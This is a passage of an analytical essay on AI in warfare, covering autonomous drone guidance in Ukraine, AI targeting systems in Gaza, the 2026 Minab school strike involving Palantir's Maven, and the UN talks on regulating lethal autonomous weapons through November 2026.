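It is harder to establish how much terminal guidance improves the results. Watling and Reynolds (2025), who do regular fieldwork in Ukraine for the Royal United Services Institute in London and have access to Ukrainian units, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their target. Bondar (2025), in the CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, wrote that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. If that is right, one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. Bondar's figures rest largely on reports from people in the Ukrainian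 drone programme. Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial in which crews flew the same missions with and without the software. Azhnyuk sells to more than 200 drone makers, who can easily check his figures for weight and range but would find it hard to check a success rate in combat.

Full autonomy remains rare or at least undocumented. In a January 2026 podcast from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Bateman and Feldstein (2026) asked why drone warfare had not yet produced it.

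### Nets, shotguns and cages

The Future of Life Institute interview also covers low-tech defences, which the war in Ukraine has since made common. Both armies hang nets over supply roads, weld metal cages to vehicles and give soldiers shotguns. A net catches the propellers or sets off the charge before the drone reaches the truck. It works equally well against drones guided by radio, fibre-optic cable or an onboard computer, because it doesn't rely on disrupting the guidance. Jammers have to break the radio link, so drones can get around them with fibre or terminal guidance.

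Nets also have limits. Explosions and weather tear holes in them, pilots look for gaps, and a convoy eventually has to leave the covered road. Nets probably do save vehicles, and the best evidence is that soldiers on both sides keep putting them up. But that doesn't show how many vehicles they save, and hit rates for covered and uncovered roads would be far more useful.

Faster drones are a more technical defence. Azhnyuk says his company's battery-powered interceptor reaches 326 kilometres per hour, while a Shahed cruises at about 220 and can reach 280. The interceptor's speed is the manufacturer's own figure, and the number of Shaheds shot down would be a better measure of the weapon.

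### Gaza: long lists and short checks

Unlike these drones, the AI systems at issue in Gaza and Iran are decision-support systems. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, and the military said it had used AI to select many of them, as McBrien, Kahn and Patja noted in *Governing the Use of Autonomous Weapons and AI in Warfare* (2024). One of the systems, the Gospel, recommended buildings and other sites as targets.

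Another system, Lavender, listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to Israeli intelligence officers cited in the +972 Magazine investigation *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024). Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, up to 3,700 of the people listed would have been wrongly identified. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference sources.

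The military has confirmed that AI helped to choose targets at great speed. The reports of the error rate and the 20-second checks come from anonymous officers. Nobody outside the military can say how many of the civilian deaths the software contributed to, because commanders also decided how many to accept in each strike.

### The school in Minab

The US air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), though other counts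 are higher.

The building had once been part of a naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images showed a wall separating it from the base since 2015 and separate entrances added by early 2016. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and left a note. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst's software had no link to the official target database and that nobody corrected the entry, despite several reviews of the site. The targeting platform also displayed general alerts about old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency", three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

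Accounts of AI's role in the school strike changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was likely. Former officers and others familiar with the campaign gave Albergotti (2026) a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, saying that the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. In September, Bloomberg cited participants in an unpublished Pentagon review who described a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, adds that some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the United States had hit the school.

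The two versions are compatible. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, and some staff at US Central Command trusted the system's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, did not assess the site. On this account, people made the original error, and the software quickly passed it on to other people who did not catch it.

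Automation bias explains only part of this. If CNN's sources are right, the platform that listed the targets also showed alerts that some of the information was old. Staff who accepted the list and dismissed the alerts were short of time and followed the output that let them go faster.

No published evidence shows that Maven chose or launched the attack by itself, and Bloomberg did not report that it did. The school might also have been hit without Maven, because the entry was already in the records. The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model in Maven, is also uncertain. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times writes that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,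 Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon's findings could settle some of these questions, but Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

### The argument that machines would make fewer mistakes

Supporters of military AI can cite the same school strike in its favor. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since software could have compared old and new satellite images, and even an internet search would have found the school. Reviewers could have requested a computer-vision comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did. After the strike, US Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

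The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made a broader version of the argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It doesn't have to shoot first to save its own life, so it can wait until it is surer of the target. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006 as evidence of how people behave. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. The survey covered only people, so it isn't evidence that a machine would meet even this low standard.

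More recently, in a US Air Force targeting exercise in January 2026, an AI system worked over 100 times faster than people did, and 97 per cent of its solutions had "tactical viability", compared with 48 per cent of theirs, according to Feffer in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*. But tactical viability concerns whether a plan would work militarily, and a plan to hit the school in Minab could have passed. Both missiles there struck the intended building, and such accuracy protects civilians only if the target is correct.

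The number of wrong strikes also depends on how fast an army can strike. If AI halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises by half. Albergotti expects automation to be safer on balance, as he believes self-driving cars are, but accepts that it could also "make deadly errors at scale". The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) goes further and states that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians.

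The case for using machines is stronger when they check a human decision than when they speed one up. A program that searches for schools on a finished target list can save lives even if it is often wrong, because an analyst can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes. If a program that proposes targets is wrong, the resulting strike may kill a building full of people. To test whether AI reduces civilian deaths overall, researchers would need to compare deaths per strike with and without it, for similar targets. The American and Israeli forces that hold those records have not published such a comparison.

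## Legal and diplomatic records: human control and the UN talks

Officers approved the names on the lists in Gaza, and according to published accounts, people also approved the strike on the school in Minab. A law that only required a person to approve each attack might have changed nothing in either place. The legal debate is therefore about what the human role should involve. Many governments and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", by which they mean that people understand, direct and can limit a weapon's use of force well enough to be held responsible for it. The last two chapters of the interview, on legal terminology and political possibilities, cover what such terms should mean and whether states could agree on them.

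### Five criteria, two weapons

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already regulates attacks with any weapon. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they must also cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. These rules do not mention machines that pick their own targets.

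*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) examines how international law applies to autonomous weapons. The German parliament's research service completed the paper for a member of the Bundestag ten days before the decisive UN conference. It finds that autonomous weapons do not in themselves violate international law. A commander can make some of the required assessments before launch, but judgments that depend on the situation at the moment of attack are difficult, especially complex ones such as proportionality.

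The paper lists five criteria for effective human control: understanding the system, predictability, supervision, effective means of intervention, and attribution of responsibility. Supervision does not guarantee effective intervention, since an operator can have a clear view and a stop button but only half a second to press it. The criteria give very different results for a ship's missile defence and for a drone hunting people in a town.

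| Criterion | Ship's missile defence on the open sea | Drone hunting people in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | The crew trains on one gun, which reacts mainly to speed and course | The operator can't tell which features of a person will trigger an attack |
| Predictable effects | Very few things fly fast and straight at a warship | The victim depends on who walks past during the search |
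| Supervision | Officers on board watch the radar picture | Supervision ends when jamming cuts the link |
| Real chance to intervene | The crew can switch the gun off, but has only seconds once a missile is close | None without a link |
| Traceable responsibility | The captain ordered the automatic mode | Commander, operator and programmer can each blame another |

The ship doesn't comfortably meet every criterion, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, too little time for anyone to check the gun's classification. The captain exercises control by deciding when and where to turn the automatic mode on. That is enough on an empty sea, where the crew can predict what the gun will shoot at, but the Patriot batteries in 2003 needed more control because there were many friendly aircraft in the sky. The criteria therefore apply to a use of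 a weapon and not to the weapon alone.

Armies want autonomy largely because enemies jam radio links, but the same jamming stops people from supervising the drone or intervening, and better software won't fix that. The Bundestag paper treats lost links and swarms as special cases. When the link is jammed, all human control must come before launch. A commander could limit the drone to attacking tanks on one road for ten minutes, which would make it more like the ship's gun. Such limits help much less when the targets are people, since a fighter may surrender or be wounded after the drone has left. The ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

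The two-tier approach would make this difference part of the law. The first tier prohibits autonomous weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of breaking humanitarian law. In the Red Cross's version, these include unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. The second tier allows other autonomous weapons but limits their targets and the area, duration, situation and scale of their use. The ship's gun would fall under the second tier and the drone under the first.

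States can accept a two-tier approach and still put very little in the first tier, the prohibitions. The UN expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), prohibits attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons. It also bars states from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, except for the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures. Those clauses mostly spell out existing duties, whereas a ban on targeting people, including soldiers, would be new.

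### Sauer's case and the campaign he criticised

Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that regulation is difficult, imperative and feasible. It is difficult because diplomats are used to banning objects and have little language for regulating a function, and because armed forces value speed too much to give it up while arms control in general is failing. He considers regulation imperative because the risk of unintended escalation and the ethical harm of letting machines kill people outweigh the military gain. He considers it feasible if states stop looking for one level of control that suits every weapon. They could instead write a positive obligation to keep people in control, with requirements that depend on the target and the surroundings.

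He wrote this before the full-scale war in Ukraine. The war has strengthened the first part of his argument, since jamming gave both armies a practical reason for autonomy that no treaty proposal removes. The third part has held up fairly well on paper, because the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the experts' draft follows the same idea.

The phrase is also a diplomatic compromise. The Pentagon's directive refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows more latitude than "control". The draft puts judgment and control side by side and drops "meaningful". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September 2026 talks whose title mentions the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

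Rosert and Sauer had warned that campaigners against autonomous weapons were using the wrong model. Earlier campaigns had argued from humanitarian law that landmines can never distinguish soldiers from children. Campaigners likewise argued that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish combatants from civilians. But this is a claim about current software, and it weakens as recognition improves. Supporters of military AI can argue the opposite, as Arkin did, and say that machines will one day make the distinction better than frightened soldiers.

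In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer proposed putting human dignity first in the case for a ban. A machine that kills a person processes a data point and cannot understand what a life is. They argue that this wrongs the victim even if he is a lawful target and the machine makes no mistake, so better engineering cannot remove the objection.

Artillery poses a difficulty for the dignity argument, because a shell can't understand what a life is either, and a soldier killed in a barrage gets no individual consideration. Defenders of the argument can answer that a gunner at least decided to shell that place at that time. That distinguishes artillery from a drone that searches a town for hours, but less clearly from one that a commander sends to a trench known to hold enemy soldiers, where the human decision is much like the gunner's. The dignity argument is probably better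 for explaining why people recoil from these weapons than for setting legal limits. The five criteria are more useful to a lawyer doing that.

### Three replies

Russia and the United States, among others, hold that existing law is sufficient. They are right that it already prohibits using a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers against anyone in a crowd of both. But it doesn't specify how much a person must know about a machine's next target. A new text's clause about control would determine whether it adds anything to existing law, and in September 2026 Türkiye tried to settle that question in advance. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

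States have still not fully agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and another objection is that they cannot regulate what they have not defined. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* attributes the lack of agreement to policymakers' difficulty in conceptualising their concerns, distrust between states, and a debate narrowed to whether to negotiate a binding treaty. The Bundestag paper also notes that no legally binding definition exists, but adds that most working definitions rest on the same few functions, as Sauer's does. Domestic and international law work with vaguer terms, such as "proportionality", so the objection looks more like a reason to keep drafting than to stop.

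The worry about cheating is harder to answer, because there is no proven way to verify that a weapon was under human control. A navy that slowed its missile defences so people could check each target would lose ships to a rival that did not. Delay matters much less for the drone in the town, where a few seconds seldom decide a war. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers also lacks an inspection system, and armies have largely kept to it. But commanders had not come to depend on those lasers, and many now depend on drones.

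### From the interview to the experts' report

States had been discussing autonomous weapons for almost a decade when Docker interviewed Sauer. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal expert meetings under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The convention's parties, now 128, decide by consensus, so one objection can block any decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the convention's Sixth Review Conference ended without progress in December 2021 after Japan, the United States and other countries blocked moves towards binding rules.

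Diplomatic efforts had picked up again by the time of the interview. In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* records that delegates still cited this call two years later. In November the CCW's parties gave the experts a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", according to the text the chair read out in a UN transcript. On 22 December, eight days after the interview appeared, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The Assembly votes by majority, so one state can't block a resolution, but its resolutions aren't binding.

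The experts worked from a "rolling text", a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. In September 2025, 42 states delivered a joint statement in favour of moving on to negotiations, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes as a highlight of the session. That autumn, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution that, according to Stop Killer Robots, urged the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against this one. The CCW's annual meeting that year lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and did little beyond setting the dates for 2026.

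The experts adopted their final report by consensus at the end of their last session, which ran into the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the report with a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that can't comply. Under pressure from Russia, the United States and others, the experts also took out a good deal:

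- references to the design and development of weapons
- all international law other than humanitarian law, such as human rights law
- the reference to ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Those cuts matter more than the usual diplomatic edits. Predictability and traceable responsibility are two of the Bundestag paper's five criteria, and it is hard to see how an operator could meet the criterion of understanding without explainability. The text keeps the words "human control" but drops much of what is needed to test for it. Rosert and Sauer's dignity argument also no longer has a basis in the text, since it is an ethical argument and the text now refers only to humanitarian law. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, adds that the United States mainly wanted latitude in how people exercise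 judgement.

Human Rights Watch still thought the text was a sufficient basis for a treaty. It counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. That majority has only moral weight, because the CCW decides by consensus.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). By the midpoint, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

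Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally to get around its veto. These details and most of the positions below come from Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, lists the seven states behind the proposal to negotiate.

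| State or group | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Blocked formal negotiations |
| United States | Five more years of talks, on optional guidelines |
| UK, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
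| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Proposed launching negotiations |

In a 2022 working paper, China supported prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it described these as lethal, indiscriminate, free of all human intervention and impossible to stop once launched, and few generals would want to buy such a weapon.

The parties reached a deal at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Over the next two years they will "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under humanitarian law, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision neither mentions nor excludes legally binding rules, and Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes the legal force of any future measures as an open question. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards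 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, explained that delegates settled on "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate". He expected the next stage to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, which is the two-tier approach in outline.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half full or half empty. There is a case for the optimistic view, since this Review Conference set a task and a date after the previous one produced nothing, and the United States got two more years of talks instead of five. A diplomat quoted by Geo News took comfort that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

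Most supporters of a treaty disagreed. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, which it had wanted within a year. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

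A comparison of the two mandates slightly favours the critics. In 2023 the parties asked for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 they asked for the instrument itself, but both times they left its nature open. The new mandate is a real step in drafting, and the experts start with an agreed description and an agreed sentence on human control. But states have made no progress on whether the rules will bind them, the question that has divided them since 2014, and the same consensus rule will apply in 2028.

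Supporters could take the issue outside the CCW, as the campaign against landmines did. After the CCW produced only weak restrictions on mines in 1996, willing governments negotiated a ban elsewhere within about a year. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably be stronger on paper, but Russia, the United States and Israel would not join. They did not join the mine ban either, and it still made mines disreputable, though mines are easier to recognise than autonomous weapons.

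### Germany: control without interaction

Germany's position has changed more in emphasis than in wording. In their 2021 agreement, the coalition parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "completely" removed from human control, and Germany was among the European states that promoted the two-tier approach in Geneva. The word "completely" allowed for weapons under partial human control, and the government has begun to make use of that. In its 2026 concept for military AI, it distinguishes human control from human interaction. A commander who sets the area, the time and the type of target would then be in control even if nobody interacts with the weapon again before it fires.

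In *Autonome Waffen*, the journalist Eckert (2026) reported in September that the government considers the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle and is also pressing for more latitude internationally. The government's preference in November for an "instrument" over a binding protocol fits that account. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, the law professor Marxsen (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the armed forces' plans. He argues that Germany should work hard for international regulation because the idea of human control still needs to be defined more clearly.

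The distinction between control and interaction is sound within limits. The captain of the frigate relies on it whenever the crew turns on the automatic mode. Sauer accepts that use, but not the same freedom for a tank in a city. The German concept is compatible with his view only if it requires interaction in such places. Its wording could equally permit a drone to search a town by itself because an officer had drawn a box around the town on a map.
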